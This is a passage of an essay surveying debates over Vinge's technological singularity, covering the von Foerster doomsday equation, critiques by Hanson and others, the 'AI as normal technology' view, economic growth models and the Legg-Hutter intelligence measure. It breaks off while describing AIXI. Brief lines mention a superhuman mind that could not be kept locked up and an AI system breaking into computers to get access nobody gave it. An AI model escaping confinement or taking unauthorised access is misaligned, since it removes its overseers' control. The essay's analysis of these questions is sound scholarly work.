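Vinge then argued that progress would speed up. Animals mostly adapt no faster than natural selection allows, but people can solve many problems thousands of times faster by trying things out in their heads first. A mind that ran such simulations even faster would make the future as different from human history as humans are from other animals. Such a mind could also design better minds, a process that the mathematician I. J. Good had called an "intelligence explosion" in 1965. Good hoped the first superintelligent machine would be docile enough to tell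 us how to control it. Vinge replied that it would no more be our tool than people are the tools of rabbits, so "tool" is the first familiar concept he expected to stop applying.

Speed alone would not put a mind beyond our concepts, because a person who thinks much faster is still a person. A mind that ran a million times faster than ours would live through about 2,700 years in one of our days. Vinge called this "weak superhumanity" and thought nobody could keep such a mind locked up for long. He then asked whether a dog's mind, run at very high speed through a thousand years of experience, would ever arrive at a human insight. He used "strong superhumanity" for a mind that differs from ours as ours differs from the dog's. The argument depends heavily on the step from weak to strong superhumanity, which he supported mainly by analogy. He admitted that it is hard to say precisely what strong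 superhumanity would be like.

Vinge expected superhuman intelligence to be beyond human understanding in a way that earlier inventions were not, and he often used a goldfish to explain the difference. If Mark Twain visited the twenty-first century, someone could explain it to him in a day or two, but nobody could explain it to a goldfish. In a 2008 interview, which Orban reproduces in *Remembering Vernor Vinge*, Vinge remarked that a goldfish could not understand what he and his interviewer were doing that afternoon.

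Vinge guessed that superintelligent minds would exchange information far faster than speech or writing allows, and could copy and merge pieces of themselves. Their self-awareness might grow or shrink to fit the problem. Our concept of a person assumes that each body has one self, which cannot be divided or merged with another. If a woman makes a promise and then copies herself, and one of the copies merges with a stranger, this concept does not settle who has to keep the promise. Vinge thought the classical frame of good and evil would fail too, because it rests on the idea of "isolated, immutable minds".

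The problem would arise even if the future went very well. In *Singular Visionary* (Kelly, 1995), Vinge said that a mind that lived for many thousands of years without growing would end up like a tape loop, while one that kept growing would eventually have little in common with the person it started as. He compared a person's essence to a thimble of indigo dye. The dye turns a bathtub of water quite blue, but as the container gets larger, it eventually becomes like a thimbleful in the Atlantic.

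This part of the argument is about particular concepts and which of their assumptions would turn out false, much as the ventilator made it false that breathing and heartbeat end together. Vinge even suggested a replacement rule for telling one self from another, based on the bandwidth of the connection between them. That is hard to reconcile with his remark to Kelly that things are "completely unknowable beyond that point", because explaining how the concept of a self would fail requires knowing something about what comes after that point.

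### A formula with a date in it

In mathematics, a singularity is a point where a function stops behaving normally, often because its value becomes infinite, as 1/*x* does when *x* reaches zero. A singularity in a model of something real usually means that the model has stopped describing the thing. In one model, for example, the human population becomes infinite on a date that has now passed.

In *Doomsday* (1960), von Foerster, Mora and Amiot, who worked in an electrical engineering department at the University of Illinois, started from the usual equation for a growing population of size *N*:

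d*N*/d*t* = *aN*.

If the growth rate *a* is constant, the population doubles at regular intervals and never becomes infinite. Biologists often let *a* fall as *N* rises, because crowded animals compete. Von Foerster and his colleagues guessed that *a* rises with *N* in human populations, because people can communicate and so form coalitions against nature, and larger coalitions might be more effective. They made *a* proportional to *N* raised to the power 1/*k*. If *k* is exactly 1, the population grows at a rate proportional to its square. 1/*N* then falls linearly with time, and *N* becomes infinite when 1/*N* reaches zero.

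They fitted the constants to 24 estimates of world population from the time of Christ to 1958 and found *k* = 0.99, which gives

*N* = 1.79 × 10¹¹ / (2026.87 − *t*)^0.99,

where *t* is the year. The date had a margin of error of five and a half years either way. The decimal .87 falls in mid-November, and the exact day was a joke, since 13 November was von Foerster's birthday, as a population scientist told Gibbs (2026), in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*.

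The time the population needs to double is always about half the time left. (Von Foerster and colleagues print the factor as 0.445, but their own equation gives 0.503, which the table uses.)

| Start of year | Population by the formula | Doubling time by the formula | Actual population |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 billion | 34 years | 3.0 billion |
| 1993 | 5.5 billion | 17 years | 5.5 billion |
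| 2016 | 17 billion | 5.5 years | 7.5 billion |
| 2026 | 205 billion | 5 months | 8.3 billion |

The formula worked well for about three decades after its publication, and a historian told Gibbs that it began to go wrong only around 1993. But anyone could have known long before then that it would fail. From about May 2025 it requires the population to double in less than nine months, so every woman alive, of any age, would have had to bear twins. Its makers also pointed out that it puts the first human being about 200 billion years ago, long before the universe began.

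So the infinity meant that the formula had to break down by 2025 at the latest, but it could not be used to predict when or why. The formula broke down in the 1990s because people chose to have fewer children. Von Foerster and his colleagues had considered that possibility, and called for a "peoplo-stat", a control that would bring the average family down to just over two children. Rocha, who discussed the work with von Foerster, recalls in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation* (2026) that von Foerster never expected a doomsday. He wanted to show that past data are a poor guide to systems that regulate themselves.

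Yakovenko (2025), in *The Math of Human Population Growth and CO2 Emissions*, replaces the infinity with a peak. His curve follows the old one closely from about 1700 to 2000, then flattens and reaches its maximum around 2030. That date may well be too early. Although the old model failed, correcting it did not require a new concept of population, and the words "birth", "death" and "family size" still describe what happened well.

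This does not refute Vinge, because no new kind of mind appeared in 1993, but it shows that an infinite value in a model is no reason to expect an incomprehensible world. Vinge agreed, and later wrote that "singularity" was a metaphor for a place where a smooth, simple model fails and a more complicated description becomes necessary. He called the suggestion of infinity probably the word's greatest weakness. The metaphor therefore supports a weaker claim than "unknowable", because it still allows for a description.

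### What a novelist can suppose but not imagine

Vinge also drew evidence from his own trade, science fiction. He reported that more and more writers of "hard" science fiction, who try to work out in detail what technology might do, felt "an opaque wall across the future". They had once been able to set the unknowable millions of years away, but now even a story about trade between planets seemed to need characters whom no human author could write. In a later version of the essay, Vinge added that science-fiction writers have a "bag of tricks" for keeping superhuman machines out of their plots. His own trick, in *A Fire Upon the Deep* (1992) and related stories, was to divide the galaxy into zones, including a Slow Zone where technical progress levels off after a few hundred years.

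An author who cannot write a character's thoughts may still be able to say a good deal about the character. In *Solaris* (1961), by the Polish novelist Stanisław Lem, an ocean that covers a whole planet appears to be a single mind. It steadies the planet's orbit around two suns and sends the crew of a research station living copies of people they remember. Generations of scientists have measured the ocean and named the shapes it forms, but none of them can say what it wants, or whether "want" is the right word. Lem supposes that the mind exists and describes what it does, but never tries to write its thoughts.

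In *Golem XIV* (1981), Stanisław Lem tried to portray a mind far more intelligent than ours. A military supercomputer loses interest in strategy, lectures on the place of humans in nature, and eventually falls silent. Lem could not make the lectures more intelligent than he was, so he has the machine explain that it is talking down to its audience. Imagining such a mind in this way requires an author to produce its thoughts, and nobody can reliably produce thoughts much better than their own. Supposing that such a mind exists is easier, because it requires only a few general concepts and some comparisons.

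Descartes made a similar point about a polygon with a thousand sides. Nobody can picture one clearly enough to tell it from a polygon with 999 sides, but anyone who knows some geometry can work out that its interior angles add up to 179,640 degrees. Vinge's wall prevents novelists from picturing a future with superintelligence, but their experience is weak evidence on whether people can reason about that future, because novelists need to picture what they write about.

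### Expectations that lose their causes

In 1998 the economist Robin Hanson asked 34 people for written comments on Vinge's idea. Thirteen replied, and an open discussion followed on an email list (Hanson, *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*, 1998). One of the thirteen was Eliezer Yudkowsky, who later became known for his warnings about AI. He gave a different argument for Vinge's conclusion, one that does not rely on the comparison with goldfish.

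Yudkowsky argued that our default assumptions summarise what we have usually observed, and that these regularities come from evolution, the large-scale behaviour of matter, or the way mortal beings bargain and compete. He thought that none of these causes would survive superintelligence, so anyone arguing about life afterwards should have to state the argument in a form that a machine with no built-in assumptions could follow. For example, people want status because their ancestors competed for mates and allies. A designed mind has no such ancestors, so we lose that reason to expect a powerful one to want status.

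This is a good test for any single forecast, but it is much less convincing as a claim that every forecast fails, because some regularities have causes that no amount of intelligence would remove. Yudkowsky's own example was a basketball in flight. He considered its particles a hideously wasteful way to compute a simple curve, and expected a superintelligence to put the matter to better use as a computer. But that forecast relies on physics and on the concept of waste. He also said that the new minds would be better at working out what is good and more likely to act on it, which is a strong claim to make about beings to which supposedly none of our defaults apply. Vinge found Yudkowsky's comments appealing but distrusted that appeal, noting that many successful ideologies have called their goal both good and inevitable.

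Alexander Chislenko, another commentator, did not expect a single moment after which everything changes. He preferred the term "concept horizon" because a horizon depends on where the observer stands and moves as the observer does. On this view, different people lose sight of the future at different points, and some already have. Chislenko also noticed that people's worries had shifted from population to energy use, then to expansion into space, and then to computer speed and memory. Each time, all of history looked like preparation for the explosion of that one quantity. He advised people who still thought of themselves as having a fixed identity to think of themselves as processes instead. His horizon is easier to defend than Vinge's wall because it allows people to learn as they go.

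The historical theorist Zoltán Boldizsár Simon attributes the failure to how people understand change. Since the eighteenth century, Western historians have usually treated history as a continuous process in which something lasting, such as a nation or humanity, develops in stages. Simon (2020) observes that the old utopias fitted this pattern because people expected to reach them gradually, whereas today's ecological and technological dystopias take the form of a sudden event. In *Why the Anthropocene Has No History*, an essay about the human transformation of the Earth, Simon (2017) argues that unprecedented change and continuous historical process contradict each other, so explaining the first through the second is self-defeating. In *Disconnective futures*, Simon (2024) also considers runaway technology, and describes narrative as an exhausted tool for making sense of such futures.

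Simon seems right that a story about how humanity grew richer or wiser needs humanity to be there at the end. That story couldn't continue if Vinge's merging and copied minds replaced us. But many explanations don't need a continuing subject. A growth rate or a law of physics can apply both before and after a break, however sudden. Simon's argument is also hard to reconcile with Vinge's, whose best evidence is a precedent, the rise of humans among the animals. If the coming change has no precedent, we can't learn much about it from that comparison. Simon could reply that the rise of humans is not a precedent in his sense, since nobody was writing history at the time.

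### A fog instead of a wall

The philosopher Nick Bostrom complained in the 1998 discussion that "the singularity" bundled together the claims that progress will become extremely fast, that superintelligence will exist, and that nobody can predict what comes afterwards. Any of these might be true without the others. Bostrom thought the claim of unpredictability was very strong, since it means that nothing at all can be known about the world afterwards. If that were so, people would have no reason to try to bring about superintelligence in one way rather than another, or to give a machine one set of values rather than another.

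This shows that believing in complete unpredictability has unwelcome consequences, not that the belief is false. The consequences are also a little milder than they look, because someone who knows nothing about what follows the singularity may still prefer to avoid it. But Vinge could not have accepted even the milder consequences. He compared the singularity to an avalanche and said that people still have the freedom to set the initial conditions, though it may be unclear which nudge is the right one. It makes sense to talk about a right nudge if the future is very uncertain, but not if it is unknowable.

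Bostrom also predicted that a superintelligence would spread through space in a growing sphere, at a substantial fraction of the speed of light. If its makers avoided serious mistakes, it would have the values they gave it, and people could predict the outcome better from those values than by trying to follow its reasoning. He granted that people might know what such a world was arranged to achieve and still have no idea what it would be like to live in it, which is the same gap as the one between Lem's two novels. The physicist Michael Nielsen added that a prediction need not be certain, as long as it identifies some futures as more likely than others, and that physics already rules some out. For instance, a superintelligence would have great trouble sending signals faster than light, because special relativity implies that such signals would let it send messages into its own past.

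Hanson criticized the goldfish comparison for assuming that minds can be ranked on a single scale and that each can understand only those near its own level. He thought the important difference was between minds that can handle abstract ideas and minds that cannot. A goldfish fails to understand us because it has no abstract understanding of anything, and it would not understand a slightly cleverer goldfish any better. People have general language, theories of computation and several sciences of the mind, and groups of people can understand things that no member understands alone. He therefore saw no sharp horizon in our view of the future, which "just fades into a fog of possibilities, as usual". He asked Vinge to stop talking about a wall, because the idea had kept many capable people from thinking past a certain point, and some of Vinge's admirers scolded anyone who tried.

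Hal Finney, a programmer who joined the email discussion, doubted that the animals do as badly as the analogy suggests. Insects may understand nothing, but a butterfly's instincts work as a simple model of the world in which a human is a large thing to avoid. That model is quite useful to butterflies even though it captures little about humans. Lice and cockroaches have long done well with models that are no richer. Similarly, people might make a few reliable predictions about minds whose thoughts they could never follow.

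Hanson's reply seriously weakens Vinge's analogy, because goldfish are unlike us in the relevant respect. It shows less about how much people would understand. Hanson spoke of grasping the *general nature* of another mind, which one can do without following what that mind does. A beginner can learn how a chess program searches through possible moves and still have no idea why it gave up a bishop. Minds that work a million times faster than ours might also change before anyone had finished explaining them. And people who can think abstractly may still be unable to grasp some abstractions, a possibility that philosophers call cognitive closure.

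### Less understandable

Vinge conceded that he had no "killer argument" against Hanson's view and weakened his claim. He now claimed only that he expected superhuman intelligence to bring forms of progress "qualitatively less understandable than advances of the past". He found this version very credible, although he still intuitively favoured the strong one. He had also come to find a less radical possibility more plausible than before, in which the self-aware part of a superhuman mind is no deeper than a person and a vast amount of unconscious work goes on beneath it. From outside, such a mind would seem like a person with extraordinarily good intuition.

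Hanson (1998), in *Singularity*, found it hard to object much to the restated claim and turned to how fast the changes would come. He later complained that Vinge seemed to mean only that big changes would follow once superhumans existed. In 2008 Vinge still told Orban that he believed more strongly than most people in a horizon that nobody could see past. Others used the word "singularity" without that belief. The philosopher David Chalmers, in *The Singularity*, defines it as a rapid rise to superintelligence through successive generations of machines, without specifying whether anyone can predict the result.

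"Less understandable" is vague, and Vinge never said how to measure it. His claims about particular concepts are more definite, and none of the replies really answers them. Hanson accepted that people might one day exist as software, change themselves and communicate at much higher bandwidths. If people or machines can divide, copy and merge, "the same person" no longer picks out one individual, as much of ethics and law needs it to. The concept would fail because one assumption about selves had become false, not because the future was beyond understanding, and people could foresee and describe the failure, as Vinge did. Hanson also allowed that the most competitive new minds might be best understood through concepts of mind that nobody has developed yet, but he saw little reason to think that people could not develop those concepts or learn them from someone who had.

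## The view that familiar theories of technology and society are enough

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think the concept of a tool will continue to apply to advanced AI, whereas Vinge expected it to be the first familiar concept to stop applying. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they describe AI as a tool that people can and should keep under their control. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies too, so a normal technology can have major effects. In *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), Narayanan compares AI's likely effects to those of the industrial revolution. So he expects transformative AI, but he thinks existing theories of how technologies spread can describe it. Some social scientists and economists reach similar conclusions from other theories.

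### Fast inventions, slow institutions

Narayanan and Kapoor divide technological change into stages that run at different speeds. *Invention* produces new methods, such as large language models. *Innovation* turns a method into a product, such as a code editor with a built-in model. *Adoption* begins when individuals decide to use the product. Organisations and laws then have to adapt, which can take longest because many people have to agree. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) gives the example of air traffic control, which still relies on mid-twentieth-century technology, although the problems caused by the delay have become obvious.

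Electricity shows how long the last stage can take. A factory owner around 1900 who replaced a steam engine with one large electric motor gained little, because belts and shafts still carried the power to every machine. The big gains came decades later, when owners gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the building around the flow of work. The economist Paul Krugman thinks that studying this delay helped economists predict a similar one for computers. But history offers no standard curve for AI to follow. Krugman thinks two episodes that fit the pattern less well deserve equal weight: the boom after the Second World War, which did not depend on radical new technologies, and the computer boom, which faded disappointingly early.

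The comparison with electricity suggests that two firms with the same model should get very different results, depending on how thoroughly each reorganises its work, and that a better model should change little wherever something else is delaying the work. Someone who thinks of AI as an artificial mind will naturally expect its effects to grow with its intelligence instead.

### Power instead of intelligence

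Narayanan and Kapoor also want to replace the concept of intelligence with two others, capability and power. In a passage that Wladawsky-Berger (2025) quotes, they say the "slippery concepts" of intelligence and superintelligence cloud people's reasoning about advanced AI. By power they mean the ability to change one's environment. An AI system might plan a company's purchases better than any manager but be unable to buy anything until someone gives it access to a bank account. They think power is what matters for society, and that people can limit it from outside the system.

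This distinction is useful, but a system's capability can affect how much power it gets. A system that is good enough at breaking into computers can get access that nobody gave it, and a company will be tempted to let AI make purchases if its rivals do.

Narayanan and Kapoor consider superintelligence either incoherent or impossible, depending on the definition, partly because they think biology does not fix human ability. They argue that people forecast elections better than their ancestors could because they have polls and statistics, and that better AI will often make people more capable too. Scott Alexander co-wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario in which superhuman AI arrives within a few years. He replied that there is no reason to expect evolution to have given humans the best possible forecasting ability. Narayanan and Kapoor thought he had missed the point by comparing AI with the human brain,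 when they were comparing it with trained people who have good tools.

They see this as a clash of worldviews, each with its own vocabulary and way of interpreting evidence. The disagreement resembles Kuhn's case of two students who attach different laws to the word "mass", but it is easier to resolve. Both sides could say whether they mean a person alone, a person with a spreadsheet or a person with an AI system, and then run three comparisons.

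The choice of concept affects policy. People who expect superintelligence often want to slow AI development or restrict it to a few trusted organisations. Narayanan and Kapoor think such drastic measures would make things much worse if AI turns out to be a normal technology. They prefer *resilience*, the ability of institutions to absorb and recover from unforeseen harms. The law review site Jotwell points out that their argument allows for laws against present harms such as deepfakes.

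Conversely, a policy designed for decades of gradual change could be disastrous if the change takes two years. Resilience may be worth having whether change is gradual or fast. The essay *AI is not normal technology* suggests that the policy conclusions of the "normal technology" view may be correct because AI is *not* normal, since a country facing something so powerful can't risk slowing down its defences.

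### Print, markets and bureaucracies

In *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues (2025) argue that large models should be compared with print, markets and bureaucracies rather than with steam and electricity, because electricity changed society without carrying ideas. Shalizi (2025) defines a cultural technology as one that changes how ideas pass from one person to another. For example, someone who asks a chatbot for help with a job application is drawing on thousands of letters by earlier applicants. A social technology reorganises how people deal with each other.

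Prices, official statistics and language models all summarize more information than anyone could read, in a form people can use. This compression is *lossy*, meaning nobody can recover the discarded details from the summary. Comparing language models to prices leads to different expectations than comparing them to official statistics.

| Older technology | What large models have in common with it | What to expect |
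|---|---|---|
| Print | They distribute what other people wrote. | Writers and the owners of models fight over who gets paid. |
| Market prices | They summarise knowledge that no single person has. | Harms that the summary omits go unnoticed, as pollution does when prices ignore it. |
| Bureaucracies | They simplify varied cases so that an organisation can handle them. | Unusual cases get the worst treatment, and people learn to game the system. |

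*AI as Social Technology* (Farrell and Shalizi, 2026) discusses a history of nineteenth-century Chicago that shows how such a summary can shift money from one group to another. Grain merchants sorted wheat into a few grades so that buyers did not have to inspect every load. The owners of the grain elevators, where farmers sold their crops, then mixed just enough good wheat into the poor wheat for it to qualify for a higher grade. Farmers felt cheated but found it hard to explain how, because the system looked purely technical.

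Farrell and Shalizi expect people to manipulate AI systems in similar ways. Chinese provincial officials already manipulate the economic statistics by which their superiors judge them. If those superiors start relying on reports from a language model, junior officials can feed it flattering documents. Judging by how bureaucracies work, officials will probably adapt as models become more intelligent, whereas someone who thinks of the model as a mind might expect a more intelligent one to detect the manipulation. Farrell and Shalizi admit that they can't tell from the comparison with bureaucracy which side will win.

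Proponents of this view call it a scandal that Vinge's idea of the singularity still shapes the debate, and they date the real singularity to the Industrial Revolution. They also think it is a category mistake to see large models as early versions of agents with motives of their own. That last claim goes too far. Farrell and colleagues wrote in March 2025 that large models "simply sample and generate text and images", and compared them to library catalogues. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) lists some of what AI systems have done since. One run constructed a proof about the equations of fluid flow that was not in any library, and another found nearly a thousand security flaws in the Linux operating system and drafted repairs.

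Farrell and colleagues allowed that artificial agents are possible in principle, and their predictions about money and power do not depend on whether today's systems count as agents. But a system can be both a social technology and an agent. The label "social technology" also does not imply that people stay in charge, since bureaucracies, which Farrell and colleagues say have no intentions, regularly do things that hardly anyone in them wants.

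### Explosive growth in ordinary terms

Economists can describe even Vinge's explosion with quantities they already use. Let *A* be the level of technology and *R* the amount of research effort. In a common model, technology improves at the rate

d*A*/d*t* = *R* × *A*^φ.

The exponent φ is positive if past discoveries make new ones easier, and negative if the easy discoveries run out. With a fixed number of human researchers and φ below 1, the growth rate gradually falls. Now suppose that AI does the research and that better technology supplies proportionately more of it, so that *R* = *cA* for some constant *c*. The equation becomes

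d*A*/d*t* = *c* × *A*^(1 + φ).

If φ is zero, technology (*A*) grows exponentially. If φ is negative, the growth rate falls over time. If φ is positive, the growth rate keeps rising and *A* becomes infinite on a definite date, like the human population in von Foerster's formula. Genewein and colleagues note that in finite systems, frictions usually turn such growth into an S-curve long before that date. People who expect an explosion and people who don't therefore disagree partly about the size of φ and how soon the frictions begin.

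A *bottleneck* is a step that limits the whole process because nothing can substitute for it. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, use the example of medicine, where AI may speed up drug discovery but clinical trials still take years. Suppose a new drug needs three years of discovery and seven years of trials, and AI makes discovery a hundred times faster. Discovery now takes 11 days, but the whole process still takes just over seven years, which is only about 1.4 times faster than before. Even instant discovery would hardly improve on that. Halving the trials' length without any AI would save more time, cutting the total to six and a half years.

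That calculation considers speed but leaves out the quality of drug candidates. Only about one in ten drugs that enter clinical trials wins approval. If AI chose candidates that succeeded twice as often, the same number of trials would produce twice as many approved drugs, even if no trial finished sooner. So a bottleneck that delays each drug may not limit the number approved.

People also work to remove bottlenecks. Kapoor and colleagues treat them as a place to start and ask whether computer simulations could replace some of the testing. Genewein and colleagues expect any tasks that still need humans to become economic bottlenecks, which increases the pressure to automate them. theahura (2026), in *AI is not a normal technology*, thinks the whole debate depends on whether AI will eventually be able to do everything humans can. If it does, bottlenecks caused by the need for human labour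 need not last. But a trial that follows patients for five years to see whether they survive would still take five years if AI ran it.

AI workers would put some strain on the existing distinction between labour and capital. These models usually treat capital as an input that people can build more of, and labour as one that they can't manufacture. An AI worker would be capital that does the job of labour. Economists can cope with this because they define both terms by their role in production. A more serious limitation is that the equations would fit just as well if people received none of the output and had no say in its use. The equations may predict growth adequately, but they don't show whether that growth is good for people.

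### Evidence from both sides

The figures most often cited as evidence of slow adoption are getting old. In a talk also called *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan mentions an August 2024 survey in which 40 per cent of American adults used generative AI, but for only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of working hours. The publisher O'Reilly reports that, a year later, fewer than 1 per cent of ChatGPT's free users and 7 per cent of its paying users chose its "reasoning" models on a given day.

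The second figure became outdated after August 2025, when OpenAI made ChatGPT switch between models automatically. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that the use of reasoning models then rose dramatically. This fits their framework, because the change improved the product and not the underlying method. But it also shows that what looks like slow human learning may be the result of an awkward menu, which the developer can fix quickly. Adoption has also been quicker in some professions than in others. Narayanan told machine learning researchers in July 2026 that their own field was the first to face the question of how to adapt to AI.

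Physical limits could slow AI development as well as adoption, but it is unclear when. Genewein and colleagues think that progress might continue without major obstacles until at least the end of the decade, and that heavy investment in energy and giant data centres makes this credible. They consider it equally possible that the current approach to AI will reach its natural limits by then.

On the other side, Genewein and colleagues estimate that better chips, larger investments and more efficient algorithms together increase the computing power effectively available to AI about tenfold every year. They leave open whether capabilities will grow as quickly. They also think AI is plausibly already helping to improve its successors by producing better training data, though the automation of AI research has only just begun.

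In the growth model, AI that helps to improve its successors creates a feedback from *A* to *R*. This feedback doesn't establish that φ is positive. If AI takes over a larger share of the research, progress may speed up once and then stay at the new rate. Evidence for an explosion would be a series of speed-ups, each arriving sooner than the last, that more chips and staff could not explain.

Narayanan and Kapoor could also reply that a faster first stage changes little. In the drug example, doubling the speed of discovery saves only a year and a half out of ten. That reply works for hospitals, but less well for AI companies. Their framework separates developing AI from deploying it, and a company that uses AI to develop AI does both at once, without waiting for a hospital, court or regulator to reorganise. The distinction still applies here, but it no longer shows where the delays will come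 from, which is what people need it for.

Kapoor and colleagues accept that AI has progressed rapidly on tasks where success is easy to verify, but they think there is a growing gap between these tasks and open-ended ones. For example, an agent may be excellent at making a program run faster but poor at deciding which experiment is worth doing. When they had AI agents attempt open-ended AI research, expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the resulting papers. How much the gap slows progress depends on how much of AI research has, or can be given, a clear criterion for success.

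### What would count against the view

Narayanan and Kapoor do not want people to change their minds about their view whenever a new model appears. They found it strange that their essay gained readers after GPT-5 disappointed people in 2025, because they predict slow effects even if capabilities advance rapidly. They wrote that a breakthrough should not make anyone more sceptical of their view either. This is consistent, but it means that most of the evidence that arrives each month cannot be used to test their view.

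Narayanan and Kapoor expect that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people, particularly teams with simple tools, at forecasting geopolitical events or at persuading others to act against their own interests. Forecasting tournaments can test the first prediction and controlled experiments the second, once both sides agree on how large a lead would be meaningful. Narayanan and Kapoor offered these predictions as examples of a wider claim that there are few real-world tasks at which AI can far outperform people, so a clear failure of either prediction would count against that claim too.

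Their position on self-improving AI has shifted. In 2025 they wrote that their thesis would hold even if AI learned to improve itself, because many limits on its power lie outside the system. They conceded in a footnote that they were more likely to be wrong if that happened. In July 2026 Narayanan defended the framework as correct "unless and until there is some future discontinuity", and named recursive self-improvement as a possible cause. He still denied that any laboratory milestone could suddenly put everyone out of work. The new wording is more cautious, but it also makes the view harder to refute, since a discontinuity could be taken to end the period in which the framework applies rather than to show that it was wrong.

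A fairer test would look at the slow stages, where the view's claim is boldest. Narayanan and Kapoor expect the large economic effects to take decades. If hospitals or government departments reorganised around AI within a year or two because AI did most of the reorganising, that would count heavily against them. So would new firms staffed mainly by AI replacing the old ones, because nobody would have to wait for the old ones to adapt. Narayanan and Kapoor have not set a date or a number for either outcome. They do plan an early warning system to detect when AI agents cross the capability thresholds needed for large effects, and they accept that crossing them would test their claims about outside barriers much more severely.

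### Can anything be called normal?

AI resembles any past technology if the comparison is loose enough. It is like fire, for example, in being useful and dangerous. The journalist Derek Thompson explains that, on Narayanan and Kapoor's account, bubbles, winner-take-all markets and powerful monopolies are all normal for a new technology. It is then hard to think of an outcome that would be abnormal. *Is AI as Normal Technology a misnomer?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that "normal" is the wrong word if the view allows for a gradual path to something very like AGI within a few decades. Gradual effects would not by themselves show that AI belongs with earlier technologies, since a process can start slowly and still lead to something new.

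Narayanan and Kapoor answer that their thesis is about causes, not about sorting technologies into normal and abnormal ones. They argue that benefits and harms arise when people deploy AI, and that better technical design cannot remove barriers that lie outside the design. They concede that many readers find this almost tautological, but say it is worth stating because people who expect superintelligence reject it.

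The first half of that thesis is close to a truism, at least for products. The second half is not, because capable AI might find ways around the barriers or help people remove them. A comparison with the past can be just as definite if it identifies a mechanism. Hanson has long wanted people to test their abstractions on known cases, and the electric motor is a good one because historians know why early factories gained so little from it. If AI is similar, firms that add a model to their old routines should gain much less than firms that redesign the work. If both kinds of firm gain about equally, the mechanism that limited the early gains from electricity does not apply to AI.

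## The view that abstract theories of intelligence still apply

While Narayanan and Kapoor base their expectations on what AI has in common with earlier technologies, other researchers start from what all capable minds would have in common. These researchers think a few concepts, such as goal, action, evidence and reward, are general enough to apply to anything that reliably gets results. They accept that nobody may be able to follow a superintelligence's thoughts, and that "tool" and "person" may not fit it. Arbital's online reference entry *Advanced agent properties* argues that if a program is building a shell of solar collectors around a star, it hardly matters what we call it, even to people who deny that a program could be truly intelligent.

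### Predicting the result but not the moves

These researchers owe one of their main ideas to Vinge, although they reject his strongest claim. *Vingean uncertainty*, an article on the forum LessWrong, describes how someone can become less sure of what an intelligent program will do next but more sure of the outcome. Its example is Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Anyone who could predict all of Deep Blue's moves could play as well as it did by making the same moves. Its programmers gave up the ability to predict all its moves when they built a better player than themselves, as Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* points out, but they still knew that it would try to win.

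The Elo formula, which chess organisations use for ratings, puts a number on this kind of confidence. A player rated *D* points above an opponent has an expected score of

1 / (1 + 10^(−*D*/400)),

where a win counts as 1 and a draw as one half. A lead of 400 points gives 10/11, or about 0.91. The only inputs are the two ratings, which summarise past results. Someone who has never seen a chessboard could calculate the score, but the weaker player still can't say what the stronger one will play.

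A thought experiment shows the difference between predicting a program's moves and predicting whether it will win. Suppose a weak chess player assigns a probability to each move Deep Blue might make, perhaps 5 per cent each if there are twenty legal moves. A second program, RandomBlue, then picks its moves at random using those probabilities. The player's predictions for the next move are the same for both programs, but he should expect to lose to Deep Blue and has a good chance against RandomBlue. A strange move by Deep Blue is probably good for a reason he missed, while the same move by RandomBlue is probably a blunder.

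Outcomes are easier to predict in chess than they would be with a superintelligence. The rules of chess define winning, and ratings summarise players' results over many games. The first superintelligence will have no such record, and people may not know its goal. A spectator who thought Deep Blue was playing a variant won by losing every piece first would be just as confident as one who knew the real rules, but would predict the wrong result.

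*Vingean uncertainty* suggests that we might learn something about an intelligent agent without knowing its goal. If explorers found an alien machine with superconducting cables, they could guess that its makers wanted to move electricity efficiently, without knowing what the electricity was for.

### A score for any agent

Elo ratings compare players of a single game. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, proposed a score that would cover every agent and every task. They define intelligence as the "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments", and express this as

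Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−*K*(μ)) × *V*(π, μ).

The agent, π, is any rule that chooses the next action based on everything that has happened so far. It could be a program or a person pushing buttons. The task, μ, returns an observation and a reward after each action. In one example, the agent guesses how many of two tossed coins will land heads, and keeps both coins if the guess is right. An agent that always guesses "one" wins half the rounds if the coins are fair, but a more intelligent agent would notice if they were biased and change its guess. *V*(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect from the task, and the total is at most 1 for any task.

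The sign Σ means we add up the results for every task a computer could simulate, including tasks that involve chance. There are infinitely many such tasks, so they cannot all count equally. *K*(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the task, and each extra bit halves the task's weight. A task that needs ten more bits than another gets 1/1,024 as much weight.

Legg and Hutter justify these weights by Occam's razor, the principle that we should prefer the simplest hypothesis that fits the evidence. Most people continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10. The formula 2*k*⁴ − 20*k*³ + 70*k*² − 98*k* + 48 also produces those four numbers, but gives 58 next. An agent that bets on the simpler pattern will do better on this measure.

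Deep Blue gets a very low score because it can only play chess, which takes a fairly long program to describe and so has little weight. A crude program that keeps a table of which actions have paid off would score higher. This ranking makes sense if the score is meant to measure generality instead of skill.

Unlike most definitions of superintelligence, the formula does not use human ability as its standard, which is an advantage. But its weights are a substantial assumption. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports linking intelligence to good decisions across many environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor.

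Legg and Hutter describe a game in which a stranger points to twenty banknotes one by one and asks "Yes or no?" Each "yes" earns the player the note, until the thirteenth, when "yes" gets the player shot. An intelligent player notices the pattern, keeps saying "yes" and dies, while a dim one who misses it may survive by luck. Legg and Hutter accept this result because they want to measure whether an agent acts sensibly given what it knows. This is reasonable as long as such traps are rare, but we can't learn from the formula how common they are in our world.

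### The agent with the highest score

Hutter had already described an agent, AIXI, that achieves the highest possible score. It treats every task that a computer could simulate as a hypothesis about its situation, and initially gives simpler hypotheses a higher probability. After each observation, it updates these probabilities by Bayes' rule. It then considers every possible future and takes the action with the highest expected total reward.

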